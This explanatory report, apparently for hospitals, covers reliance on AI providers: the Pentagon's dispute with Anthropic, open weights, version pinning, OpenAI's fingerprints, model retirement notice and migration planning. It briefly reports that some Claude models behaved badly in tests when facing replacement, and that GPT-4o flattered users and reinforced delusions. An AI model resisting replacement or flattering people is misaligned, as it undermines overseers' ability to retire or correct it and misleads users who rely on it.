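The majority's point about future versions applies to every company that sells closed models, because each decides how to train its next one, so it can't explain why Claude was riskier than its rivals. Anthropic differed from them by refusing to sign the contract. Its lawyer argued that a customer in that position can just not buy the product, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. That is sensible for a customer with alternatives, but it would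 not have helped much on classified networks where Claude had no known equal.

A contract can make a customer dependent on the provider even when the provider can't shut the model off. Michael testified that in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. If nobody answered, a delivered model would keep running, but an officer who used it for the banned purpose would be breaking the contract. A hospital with a delivered model should get its emergency exceptions in writing in advance.

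Some buyers could upgrade a model themselves. The Pentagon needs contractors to grant it the intellectual property rights to upgrade military AI systems with or without their help, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026). In August 2025, the Pentagon published a guide to help its officials negotiate for these rights. Such rights are of little use without the people, data and chips to retrain a model. A single hospital would rarely have these, though a national health service might.

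### Running open weights

If a developer publishes a model's weights, a hospital can download them without negotiating for a copy. The developer can't recall the copy or see what the hospital asks the model, but it can decline to publish the next version. Its license may also restrict some uses, so the hospital should save the license with the weights.

Hardware is less of an obstacle than it may seem. A model with 120 billion weights, roughly the size of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, needs 240 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight. At 4 bits it needs 60 gigabytes, which fits on one high-end chip. A model with a trillion weights needs 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits, so it requires several chips. The hospital also needs staff who can keep the system running at night.

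Suppose a hosted model costs 2 cents a request, so the hospital's 10,000 daily requests cost about $6,000 a month. If running its own copy costs $20,000 a month, including staff, the hospital pays an extra $14,000 a month, or $168,000 a year. With a 1% yearly chance of a long cutoff, the copy is worthwhile as insurance only if a cutoff would cost the hospital more than $16.8 million.

A cheaper plan is to store a tested copy and pay a data center to provide chips on request. At $2,000 a month, that would be worthwhile if it saved $2.4 million per cutoff. The copy might take a day or two to start, so the hospital would still need a manual procedure for the first night. These prices are invented and the chance of a cutoff is a guess, but the stored copy costs so much less that a hospital should pay for a machine that runs all the time only if the stored copy won't meet its needs.

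The hospital also has to maintain the model's safeguards itself, which is harder with open weights than with a closed model. Attackers can download the same weights and practice on them for as long as they like without anyone noticing, and an attack that works on their copy will usually work on the hospital's. A copy in storage is safer from attack but still misses repairs, so the hospital should periodically replace it with a newer model that it has tested.

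The best open models are also some months behind the best closed models as of late 2026. A columnist in Lawfare thought it somewhat likely that open models would match Mythos 5 in a year or two, but that is a guess about one very advanced model. A hospital can learn more by running its own test cases on an open model. If last year's closed models were good enough to summarize patient records, a current open model may well be too. A delay of several months is riskier for a bank defending itself against attackers who use the newest models.

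### Exchanging American dependence for Chinese

The best open models are Chinese, so a European hospital that adopts one to avoid depending on the United States could end up depending on China. This is a serious concern if the hospital uses the model through a Chinese company's API, which is no harder to cut off than an American one. It is much less of a concern if the hospital runs a copy on its own machines, because China can't withdraw that copy and the hospital would have time to look for a successor.

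The hospital still depends on the developer in some ways. The developer chose the training data, so the model may give slanted answers on subjects that matter to the Chinese government, or have a weakness that the hospital's tests don't reveal. The hospital also has no right to future versions. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, everyone who relied on their models would be left with aging copies at about the same time. The hospital could reduce this risk by also testing an American open model such as gpt-oss-120b, even if it performed somewhat worse.

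A more immediate danger is that the hospital's own government will forbid the model. A delivered copy offers no protection against this. The Pentagon's contractors were told to remove Claude from military systems that Anthropic couldn't reach. Civilian agencies had even less time. The federal personnel office blocked Claude immediately after Trump's order of February 27. The health department also announced that it was disabling Claude, and on March 2 told its employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Lin later blocked the government-wide ban, but the agencies had already been disrupted. A hospital that plans to rely on a Chinese model in an emergency should therefore ask its health ministry now whether it would be allowed to use that model.

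## Fixing a version, and what stays free to change

A hospital that uses a hosted model relies on the provider to keep a version unchanged, whereas one with its own copy can do this itself for as long as it likes. Software companies have promised to keep versions unchanged for decades. Model providers have borrowed much of their vocabulary but usually promise less when they use it.

### What a version number promises in ordinary software

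Many developers number their releases by semantic versioning, a set of rules by GitHub cofounder Tom Preston-Werner. *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* requires the developer to first publish a precise description of how other programs may use the software. Each release then gets three numbers, such as 3.1.4. A change that could break a program written to that description raises the first number, a compatible new feature raises the second, and a bug fix raises the third. The developer must never alter a version after releasing it, so the repair for a fault in 3.1.4 goes out as 3.1.5.

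Customers can check this themselves by computing a file's hash, a short code that changes if the file is altered even slightly. A hospital that recorded the hash of the version it tested can compare it with the hash of another copy before installing that copy. However, none of this keeps a version available. Ristea and Mavroudis recall that the removal of a small package called left-pad from a public registry in 2016 broke thousands of programs that other developers were building with it.

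Customers of an online service have no file to check, so they need a different promise. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, gives its interface dated versions, such as 2026-10-28. Stripe's *API upgrades*, a page from 2022, promised not to change a customer's version until the customer was ready. Stripe's *Versioning* adds that only major releases may break existing code, while monthly releases must be compatible with it.

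Stripe's *Upgrade your integration* describes a careful way to change versions. A shop names the version it wants in each request, so it can try a newer one without committing to it. Stripe also notifies shops of events such as successful payments. During the change, a shop can receive each notice twice, in the old format and the new, and act only on the old one until its software is ready. If the new code then fails, the shop can return to the old code, and Stripe will resend the missed notices.

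A long-term support release is a version the supplier promises to maintain for a stated number of years, with security patches and important bug fixes but few new features. It suits an organization that can't retest its systems every few months. The release still changes, but in small steps that the supplier tries to keep harmless.

In a staged rollout, the supplier sends an update to a small group of customers first and to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. This works best when failures are obvious. If an update crashes one computer in a hundred, a first group of 1,000 computers should produce about ten crashes. But if an update makes a model too ready to agree with doctors, the first users may not complain. OpenAI's trial users liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Staged rollouts also make a model's name less reliable, because two customers who request the same model may get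 different versions until the rollout ends.

### Why a stable interface says little about the answers

Semantic versions and Stripe's dated versions both describe an interface, meaning what a program may send and what it will get back. For ordinary software, that covers most of what a customer cares about. For example, a function that adds up an invoice has one right answer, which the developer can describe in advance. A model's interface may specify only that text will come back in a certain field, but nearly everything that matters to a hospital depends on what that text contains.

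Payments can have the same gap. If a bank tightened its fraud rules overnight, it might decline purchases it would have accepted the day before, and the shop would still receive each refusal in the format the shop had chosen.

OpenAI's *API Overview* distinguishes a stable API from stable model behavior. The company tries to avoid breaking changes to its API, official software libraries and model families, but it warns that behavior can change between snapshots and advises customers to pin a model version and run their own evaluations. Each response includes the API version, which is still dated October 1, 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, and a hospital can learn nothing from it about the model that answered. OpenRouter, which offers many providers' models through one interface, also separates model availability from its own versioning.

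A deployer can fix the format of the answers more tightly. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes a setting that makes a model's output match a schema, a formal description of the form an answer must take. A hospital could require the model to mark every blood test as either "urgent" or "routine". Unexpected phrasing would then never make its software fail. But if a new snapshot marked a dangerous potassium level as "routine", the answer would still match the schema.

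Default settings can cause similar trouble. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.1 reasoned with medium effort unless the customer chose otherwise. GPT-5.1's default was none, so it answered without reasoning first. A deployer that upgraded by changing only the model's name in its requests would have switched off the reasoning without causing an error in its software. It could have avoided this by specifying the reasoning effort in every request.

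Semantic version numbers would be hard to assign to models. Semantic versioning defines a bug fix as an internal change that corrects wrong behavior, but retraining a model to correct one fault usually changes many other answers slightly, and nobody has a full list of the right answers. Whether an update breaks something also depends on the customer. Shorter answers might please a chatbot's users but break a hospital tool whose doctors relied on the model to mention every drug interaction. A provider can't choose one number that fits both, but it could still follow the simpler rule that a released version never changes.

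### The update that CrowdStrike's customers couldn't hold back

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors computers for signs of attack. On July 19, 2024, one of its updates crashed millions of Windows devices worldwide, according to The Hacker News (2024). Many customers had taken precautions against a bad update, but these applied to a different part of the product.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says customers had complete control over new versions of the sensor, the program that runs on each computer, and could keep their computers one or two versions behind the newest. But CrowdStrike also sent sensors small content files that described new attack techniques, and customers could not hold these back by choosing an older sensor version. CrowdStrike stressed that the files were configuration data, not code.

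The fault had been in the sensor since February. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a new version of the sensor could detect attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. The definition for this feature listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. The tests missed the mismatch because their rules all had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position, so the sensor never checked that input. Four sets of rules that CrowdStrike released in March and April caused no problems.

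One of the two sets CrowdStrike released on July 19 was the first to specify a real value for the 21st input. Its automatic checker passed the file because the checker also worked from the definition with 21 inputs. When a sensor looked for the missing input, it read past the end of its list into other memory, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that came online later but did not repair those that had already crashed, and it took until July 29 to bring about 99% of sensors back online. A staged rollout would probably have limited the damage to the first group. CrowdStrike already released new sensor versions in stages, starting with its own staff and then early adopters, but had not required the same for content files.

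Outside testing didn't cover later content files either. CrowdStrike puts each new Windows sensor through a Microsoft certification program, which tests it with the content files current at the time, so a test in February could not have included a file from July. A hospital that tests a hosted model has the same problem. It tests the weights together with that day's safety classifier and router, which the provider may replace the following week.

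CrowdStrike had a good reason for treating content files differently. They let it respond quickly to new attacks, and a customer that delayed every file by a week would be less well protected during that week. After the outage, CrowdStrike kept the quick updates but began releasing them in stages, with a waiting period between groups. It also let customers choose where and when to install them, and offered release notes. A hospital can now decide whether a new file is worth the risk on its emergency department's computers.

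A bad update to a hosted model would be easier to undo than one that crashes a hospital's computers, because the provider can restore its own machines without sending anyone to the hospital. But it could also last much longer, because staff would notice a crashed computer within minutes and would not notice a slightly worse diagnosis as quickly.

### What a pinned model keeps fixed

A deployer that pins a snapshot avoids the frequent model changes behind an alias. DeepSeek pointed "deepseek-chat" to a new release roughly every two months, so a hospital that tested the model under that name once a year would have missed about five releases between tests. OpenAI redirected "chat-latest" on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026, according to its *Changelog*.

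Even a pinned snapshot's behavior can change. An older Anthropic page, *Choosing a model*, stated that models with the same snapshot date were identical on every platform and did not change. Anthropic now promises only that the weights stay fixed, and warns that changes to the software around them occasionally cause minor differences in behavior. It tells customers that such a change is the most likely cause if a stable model starts to behave unexpectedly.

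The newer wording is more useful because it shows customers where to look. But the provider decides what counts as "minor", and the routing and server faults of August and September 2025 were serious for some customers even though the weights had not changed. The following table shows what can typically still change after a customer pins a version.

| Part of the service | Does pinning fix it? | What the deployer can do |
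|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, on the provider's word | Use a snapshot's identifier, not an alias |
| Router and safety classifier | No | Log which model answered each request |
| Default settings, such as effort | Not in every product | State them in each request |
| System prompt | No, but an API customer writes its own | Keep each version with its test results |
| The provider's search and other tools | No | Build its own or retest often |
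| Format of responses | No, but an interface version may | Check every response automatically |

Some of these parts are useful only because they change. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released health care versions of four models, including "gpt-6.2-astra-healthcare", which combine a model with software designed for clinical questions. Their web searches use a dedicated index of medical sources. A hospital would want that index to include a drug warning from last week, so it would have to accept that the same model could answer the same question differently on Monday than on Friday.

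A safety classifier also has to change, since attackers keep looking for ways past it. CrowdStrike could let customers delay its content files because those files mainly protect the customers themselves, but a safety classifier also protects other people from the customer. If every deployer could postpone classifier updates, one who had found a way to misuse the model could postpone them forever. A provider therefore has a good reason to keep control of the classifier even when a customer has pinned everything else.

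That reasoning doesn't apply to every repair. When OpenAI corrected the image fault in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September, the change mainly affected customers who sent images. OpenAI changed the service behind the existing names, whereas semantic versioning would have required it to leave the faulty version alone and release the repair under a new number. Most customers probably preferred getting the repair automatically, and the models were so new that few could have built much around the fault. A hospital that had been sending X-ray reports to the same model for a year would have more reason to want the old version kept for a few weeks while it tested the new one.

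Deployers should also record which interface they tested, because a provider may offer the same model through several. In *OpenAI Responses API changes models’ behavior*, AI safety researchers reported that some models they had trained further through OpenAI's service answered certain prompts differently through the newer Responses API, too consistently for chance to explain. They suspected that the newer interface encoded prompts differently, but only OpenAI could confirm this. Models with unusual extra training may be more sensitive to such details than ordinary ones, so other deployers may not see a difference, but the finding is a reason to repeat tests after changing interfaces.

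### Connecting a version to its safety tests

Deployers want to know whether a provider's safety report applies to the model version they have pinned. Abraham and Bucknall examined this as part of scoring nine providers on 29 questions, on subjects including version names, published changes and safety evaluations. The average score was 44.4%.

| What the provider does | Providers out of 9 |
|---|---:|
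| Uses names that identify a version | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a version that customers can pin | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 |
| Lets outsiders link a response to its safety evaluation | 0 |

OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives safety results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not specify which snapshot produced them. API customers choose a particular snapshot, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". A hospital that pins that snapshot cannot tell from the report whether OpenAI tested the same model.

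Only Anthropic names the snapshot it evaluated. It says it tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, but for some dangerous abilities it reports the highest result from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst a model might do, but it is less helpful to a deployer who wants to know how the released version behaves.

Even if the report named the snapshot, customers would have to trust the provider to run it, because no provider in the study offered a public way to check that the weights, system prompt and classifier behind a response matched those in the report. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, comes closest to the practice in ordinary software. It identifies each version by a hash and keeps old versions available, so a customer can request exactly the version it tested but must still trust Replicate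 to run it.

Chatbots are even harder to match to a report. None of the seven providers with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which snapshot the chatbot used at a given time, so a safety result for the API may not apply to the chatbot that a hospital's staff use.

The average score is less informative than the individual counts. Some questions with numerical answers, such as how many days' notice a provider gives before retiring a model, can earn up to three points, while a working link between a response and its evaluation would earn one. Cohere, a Canadian provider, received 62.9% of the points available to it, the highest percentage in the study, yet its terms forbid customers to use the service for benchmarking. A provider's total is therefore a poor guide for a hospital that cares most about checking a model's safety.

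One author did all the scoring. The other checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the providers independently, so there is no measure of how often two raters would disagree. The zero in the last row is probably more reliable than the average, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples and found none. The study covers only what providers make public. A provider may keep an exact internal record of the snapshot it tested, and a large customer might persuade it to put that record in a contract.

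### What OpenAI's changing codes show

OpenAI has included a system fingerprint with some of its responses, a code that gives customers one clue about the system running a snapshot. According to OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), the code would change if the customer altered its request settings or if OpenAI updated the numerical configuration of its servers, which it might do a few times a year. A customer that saw a new code would know that the model's answers might change.

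By 2026, the codes were changing far too often for that. Ristea and Mavroudis sent 11,600 identical requests to each model name over two months, so they attributed the variation in the following table to OpenAI.

| Model name | Type | Different codes | Share of the most common code |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
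| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |

A simple calculation shows why a hospital couldn't use these codes as an alarm. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the shares of the different codes. The chance that two responses picked at random have the same code is

*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²,

which can't be larger than the largest share. For the steadiest snapshot, it is therefore at most 18.8%. If the hospital compared two randomly chosen responses from those two months, it would find different codes at least 81% of the time. An alarm that sounds that often is useless.

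Some of the variation comes from servers running side by side. In *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a developer described sending four requests to an older OpenAI model and getting one code three times and another once. A customer may therefore see a code change and change back without an update from OpenAI in between.

The codes do contain some information about the model. The alias "gpt-4o" and the August 2024 snapshot had 121 codes in common, as expected if the alias pointed to that snapshot. The May and November 2024 snapshots shared no codes with any other name. So a code seems to depend on both the model and the servers. One snapshot could have many codes because the same weights ran on many different server configurations, but new weights would also produce a new code, so the number of codes isn't enough to tell which happened.

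It also cannot show whether the answers changed in a way that matters. Different chips and programs may add the same numbers in a different order, and rounding can then make the totals differ. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, each addition rounds back to 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A model performs billions of such operations to choose a word. Rounding almost never changes the choice if one word is far more likely than the others, but when two words are nearly tied, it can change the choice and then everything that follows.

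This is more likely to happen in longer answers. If each word had a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming out differently, a 100-word answer would be identical about 90% of the time, and a 1,000-word answer 37% of the time. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through Azure, warns customers that answers are generally less repeatable when the request sets a higher length limit.

Identical codes do not guarantee identical answers. In its 2023 demonstration, OpenAI asked GPT-3.5 five times for a short news item about a journey to Mars, with settings meant to make the output repeatable. All five responses had the same code, but they included four different texts. Each described the same rover landing, mostly in similar words. Two answers to a doctor's question can likewise differ in wording and still give the same advice.

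Ristea and Mavroudis are therefore right that nobody can use the code to confirm that a snapshot is the system they tested. But their study counted codes and did not compare answers, so it does not show that OpenAI's pinned models kept changing their behavior. A hospital would have to test a model's diagnoses to find out whether they had changed.

OpenAI has marked the fingerprint as deprecated and left it out of the Responses API, which customers must use if they want GPT-6 Astra to call tools. GPT-6 Astra also doesn't accept custom values for temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word, so customers can't lower it to make tests more repeatable. But OpenAI still gives every request an identifier and recommends that customers log it. If a hospital stores that identifier with the date, the settings and the answer, it can at least show OpenAI when the answers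 began to differ and which requests to investigate.

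## Preparing for a model's retirement

Pinning a snapshot keeps a deployer's model the same only while the provider keeps that snapshot in service. Providers first announce that a model will be withdrawn (deprecation), then stop serving it on a later date (retirement). Between the two, the deployer has to find and test a replacement. Providers differ widely in how much time they allow for this.

### Why providers retire models

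A model takes up chips even when hardly anyone uses it, because its weights fill the same amount of memory however few requests it gets. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retires old models to make room for new ones. Each extra model also needs upkeep. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* lists customer support, evaluation and safety monitoring as examples.

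An older model may also fall short of current safety standards. When someone finds a new way around safeguards, the provider has to check every model it still serves, and a fix designed for the newest model may not work on one released two years earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their newer models as safer. Those descriptions are partly advertising, but a provider with fewer models can monitor each one more closely.

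A hospital that pinned a snapshot gets a year or more of changes at once when the model is retired, on a date the provider chooses. The hospital wrote its prompts for the old model and its staff learned which answers to double-check, but the replacement may make different mistakes, even if it makes fewer.

### What the official policies promise

The table compares the policies of three providers and two cloud hosts. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs Bedrock, has two policies. *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers models launched on Bedrock before September 7, 2026, and *Model lifecycle* covers later ones.

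| Service | Minimum lifetime | Notice of retirement | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | No general minimum | 6 months; 3 for specialized variants and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Fail |
| Anthropic's API | An earliest date for each model, usually a year after release | 60 days | Fail |
| Google's Gemini API | No general minimum | From none to 103 days in 2026 | Often go to a newer model |
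| Google Cloud | No general minimum | Date announced after the next stable version is out | Fail |
| Bedrock, older models | 12 months | 6 months | Fail |
| Bedrock, newer models | Set for each model | 6 months or 45 days | Fail |
| Microsoft Foundry | 18 months for most models | Date set at launch; reminder 60 days before | Go to a newer model or fail, depending on the deployment |

These periods are not guaranteed. OpenAI allows itself to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons, and Microsoft reserves the right to make emergency retirements.

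OpenAI gave GPT-5's customers the full six months' notice, from June 11 to December 11, 2026. But on October 14, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API on January 14, 2027. That is three months' notice for models that appear to fall under the six-month rule, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in its list of retirements.

Anthropic has kept its promise of 60 days' notice before retiring a model, but customers should no longer expect more. In 2025, it gave 189 days' notice for Claude Opus 3 and 114 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Its six announcements from December 2025 to November 2026 each gave 60 to 62 days. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its earliest possible retirement date on October 15, 2026 and was still in service in early December, so a hospital that uses it could receive notice at any time.

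Google's recent customers had the least time to prepare. When Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users on September 18, it said that it had not deprecated them and would keep serving them until further notice. It deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash 45 days later. From December 1, it sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13 with an introductory price valid until the end of the year. Eight weeks later, in October, it announced the model's deprecation and rerouted its requests on the same day.

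Preview models, which providers offer for early trials, are even riskier. A developer complained in *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a thread on Google's forum, that Google had promised two weeks' notice but had given only 11 days.

Rerouting requests from a retired model to its replacement keeps a chatbot running, but in a hospital it can be worse than returning an error, because doctors may act on answers from a model that nobody there has tested. Microsoft lets customers with standard deployments choose to upgrade automatically when a new default model appears, to upgrade automatically when the current model retires, or never to upgrade automatically. With the third option, the deployment stops working when the model retires. A hospital with a good manual procedure to fall back on should usually choose that option.

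For example, on March 31, 2026, Microsoft moved standard deployments of two GPT-4o snapshots to GPT-5.1. It had not offered GPT-5.1 on standard deployments before that day, so customers could test the new model beforehand only on another deployment type.

### Warnings that software can read

An email about a model's retirement may go to someone who has left the hospital. Web standards also let a server announce a retirement automatically in headers, which are short labeled lines added to its responses. The Deprecation header gives the date from which a service counts as deprecated, and the Sunset header gives the date on which it should stop. A hospital's software could check every response for these headers and alert an engineer when one appears, but this works only if the provider sends them.

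OpenAI's list of available models also has an optional field for the shutdown date, which a program can check every night. AWS and Microsoft publish each model's lifecycle stage in a similar way. Programmers need to read the definitions carefully, because a "deprecated" model in Microsoft's documentation still works for existing customers, while "Deprecated" in the data its API returns means that the model has already stopped.

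### One model with several end dates

A host can keep a model after its developer has retired it, or drop it earlier.

| Model | End on the developer's own API | End at a host | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | April 20, 2026 | September 10, 2026 (Bedrock, most regions) | 143 days later |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2026 | January 8, 2027 (Bedrock) | 156 days later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 30, 2026 | April 8, 2027 (Bedrock) | 129 days later |
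| Cohere's Command R | September 15, 2025 | August 19, 2026 (Bedrock) | 338 days later |
| GPT-4.1 | January 14, 2027 | October 14, 2026 (Azure) | 92 days earlier |

Abraham and Bucknall point out that nobody published an explanation of the gap for Command R. The date for GPT-4.1 comes from Microsoft's retirement schedule.

A single host may retire a model on different dates in different regions. AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku* shows that the model remained available after September 10 in six regions. AWS scheduled its retirement for November 13 in Seoul, Mumbai, Singapore, Zurich and São Paulo, and for November 27 in Canada. Customers there had the model for longer but got much less formal notice, because AWS began the notice period in those regions only in mid-October. A Zurich hospital had 31 days' notice, although AWS promises six months in its policy. The hospital would have had more warning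 if it had noticed that AWS gave other regions notice in March.

A cloud company may also sell the same model through two services with different retirement dates. AWS customers can use Claude through Anthropic's own platform, which follows Anthropic's dates, or through Bedrock, which sets its own. *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a question on Google's forum, reports that Google listed a retirement date of October 20, 2026 for the model on one service and had announced none on the other. A deployer therefore needs to record the exact service and region as well as the model.

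Bedrock's later retirement dates come with two conditions. For older models, the developer may raise prices about three months before retirement. Existing customers may also lose access to a deprecated model if they don't use it for 15 days, so a hospital that keeps one only for emergencies could find it unavailable when needed. Sending the model a few requests every day would prevent this.

### The removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT

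OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Many users protested, and the company restored the older model for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised ample notice of any future retirement, according to Nairametrics (2026).

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) said it had earlier brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming and preferred the model's conversational style. It said most people had since moved to GPT-5.2 and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

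Fortune (2026) calculated that this could mean about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The percentage understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, and most ChatGPT users don't pay.

Many of those who objected missed the way GPT-4o talked with them, which an ordinary accuracy test would not measure. They said, in Fortune and to one another, that GPT-5.2 did not understand them in the same way. One wrote that other models could say "I love you" but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". Part of the difference was deliberate, because OpenAI had added safeguards to its newer models to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kind of relationship these users had formed.

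VentureBeat reported that a critic named Terre considered GPT-4o unsafe because it tended to flatter people, mirror their emotions and reinforce delusions. He took the campaign to save it as evidence that it had shaped its users' preferences. The model's sycophancy in April 2025 makes the safety concern credible. But some users depended on it for their work, and attachment to a familiar tool doesn't prove manipulation.

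Fifteen days was very little time after a promise of ample notice, though the August episode had warned users that the model might be withdrawn again. Business customers could keep using GPT-4o in custom chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's help pages, and two of its snapshots were due to stay in the API for almost another year. A hospital whose staff relied on the ChatGPT app would have faced a much tighter deadline than one whose software called the API, so hospitals cannot assume that API notice periods also cover the app.

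### Preserved weights

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, and models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to record any preferences the model expressed about future models, though it did not promise to act on them.

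Anthropic's reasons were that some users value a particular model, researchers need old models for comparisons, and some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. It also takes seriously the possibility that models have welfare of their own. Anthropic hopes to make past models available again someday, which endoflife.date, a site that tracks product lifetimes, also describes only as a possibility.

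Preserving a model is much cheaper than running it. A trillion weights at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. To answer a hospital's requests, Anthropic would also need expensive chips, software that still works with the old model, up-to-date safety classifiers and engineers to fix faults. The commitment gives customers no right to any of this. If Anthropic restored a model years later, it would probably run it with a new router and new classifiers, so the hospital would have to test it again.

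Preserving a model's weights could still help after an accident. If investigators wanted to know why a retired model had missed a dangerous drug interaction at a hospital, Anthropic could in principle load the weights and ask the question again. Investigators would learn far more if the hospital had kept the original request, settings and answer.

Some customers may be able to buy continued service. OpenAI says developers can sometimes reserve dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, and AWS allows private arrangements between a customer and the model's developer. Microsoft grants no extensions. A hospital that needs such an arrangement should negotiate it well before the retirement date.

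### Moving to a replacement

The hospital should first find every use of the old model. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model and by API key, the password that identifies a program. This reveals forgotten tools, but the hospital should check a full year of usage, because a program that summarizes quarterly infection reports may not have run last month. The hospital also needs to ask its software suppliers which models their products use.

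Next, the hospital needs a fixed set of test cases, made up of real requests with private details removed and the answers its experts consider acceptable. The set should include rare, dangerous situations as well as everyday ones. The hospital should store these cases and its prompts on its own systems. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the end date for its evaluation tool and for a feature that stored customers' prompts, so customers who kept their material there had a second migration to manage.

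It then runs both models on the same cases. It must do this while the old model is still available, and save every answer, because it can't get new answers from that model later. Some requests may fail outright, which is easy to detect. For example, since October 2026, the newest version of Anthropic's API has rejected any request that sets the temperature. A replacement can also write longer and more cautious summaries, omit data fields or use its tools in a different order without raising any error, according to news.baeke.info's (2026) summary of Microsoft's migration process. Google Cloud warns customers that such changes are hard to predict without testing.

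People who know the work should review the differences, ideally without knowing which model wrote which answer. Suppose the two models disagree on 60 of 1,000 cases, and the new model is right in 35 of them and the old one in 25. The new model is one percentage point more accurate, but it also makes 25 errors that the hospital's staff have never seen before. If 20 of those involve patients with kidney disease, the hospital needs to fix that before it switches, even though the new model is better on average.

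The provider's recommended replacement may be unsuitable. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a developer reported that a retiring preview model was the only one that could do a particular task reliably. The developer said that Gemini 3 Flash gave false answers 90% of the time and that Gemini 3.1 was too expensive. This is one person's account of one task, but it is a good reason to test several candidates, including models from other providers.

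OpenAI retires fine-tuned models, which customers have trained further on their own examples, along with the models they are based on. It will also stop letting existing customers start new training through its self-service platform on January 6, 2027, eight days before GPT-4.1 shuts down. A hospital with its own version of GPT-4.1 would have to finish training a successor before then, or use a general model with better prompts. Azure plans to keep running fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 until October 2027.

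After the review, the hospital can send the new model copies of live requests without letting anyone act on its answers. It can then move 5% of the real work to the new model, later 25%, and finally all of it. Meanwhile, it keeps the old model, prompts and code ready so an engineer can switch back within minutes. Microsoft supports this for customers with reserved capacity, who can run the old and new deployments side by side. Its other method moves the traffic within 20 to 30 minutes, which is convenient but leaves no time for a gradual transfer.

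### A 120-day job with 60 days' notice

Suppose a hospital needs 120 days for all of this and uses Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic announced the model's retirement on November 23, 2026, with an end date of January 22, 2027. To finish in time, the hospital would have needed to follow this calendar:

| Start date | Days left | Work |
|---|---:|---|
| September 24 | 120 | Update the inventory and the test cases |
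| October 4 | 110 | Adapt prompts and code to the new model |
| October 24 | 90 | Run both models on the same cases |
| November 13 | 70 | Review the differences |
| December 13 | 40 | Obtain approval from the safety committee |
| December 23 | 30 | Transfer the work gradually |
| January 22 | 0 | Opus 4.5 stops |

To be ready when Opus 4.5 stopped, the hospital needed to have finished the first three steps and spent ten days on the review by the time the notice arrived on November 23. If it had started only when the notice arrived, it would have had no approved model for the first 30 days after Opus 4.5 stopped, and the gradual transfer would have taken another 30 days.

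Even this calendar is too tight, because the transfer ends on the day the old model is retired and the hospital can't go back if a fault appears the following week. To keep Opus 4.5 available for 30 days after the full transfer, the hospital would have had to start on August 25.

That affects the choice of replacement. Anthropic recommended Opus 5.5, whose earliest retirement date suggests that it came out on September 22. A hospital that started in August could not have tested it and would have done better to validate Opus 5, which was already available. Microsoft's customers have a similar problem because the company names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement. A deployer with a slow approval process has to pick a good model from those already available, before the provider recommends one.

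If validation takes *V* days and notice is *N* days, the work must start at least *V* − *N* days before the notice. Since nobody outside the company knows when the notice will come, it is safer to count back from the earliest possible retirement date. For Claude Fable 5.2, that date is November 9, 2027, so a hospital that needs 120 days should start by July 12, or by June 12 if it wants 30 days in which it can still switch back.

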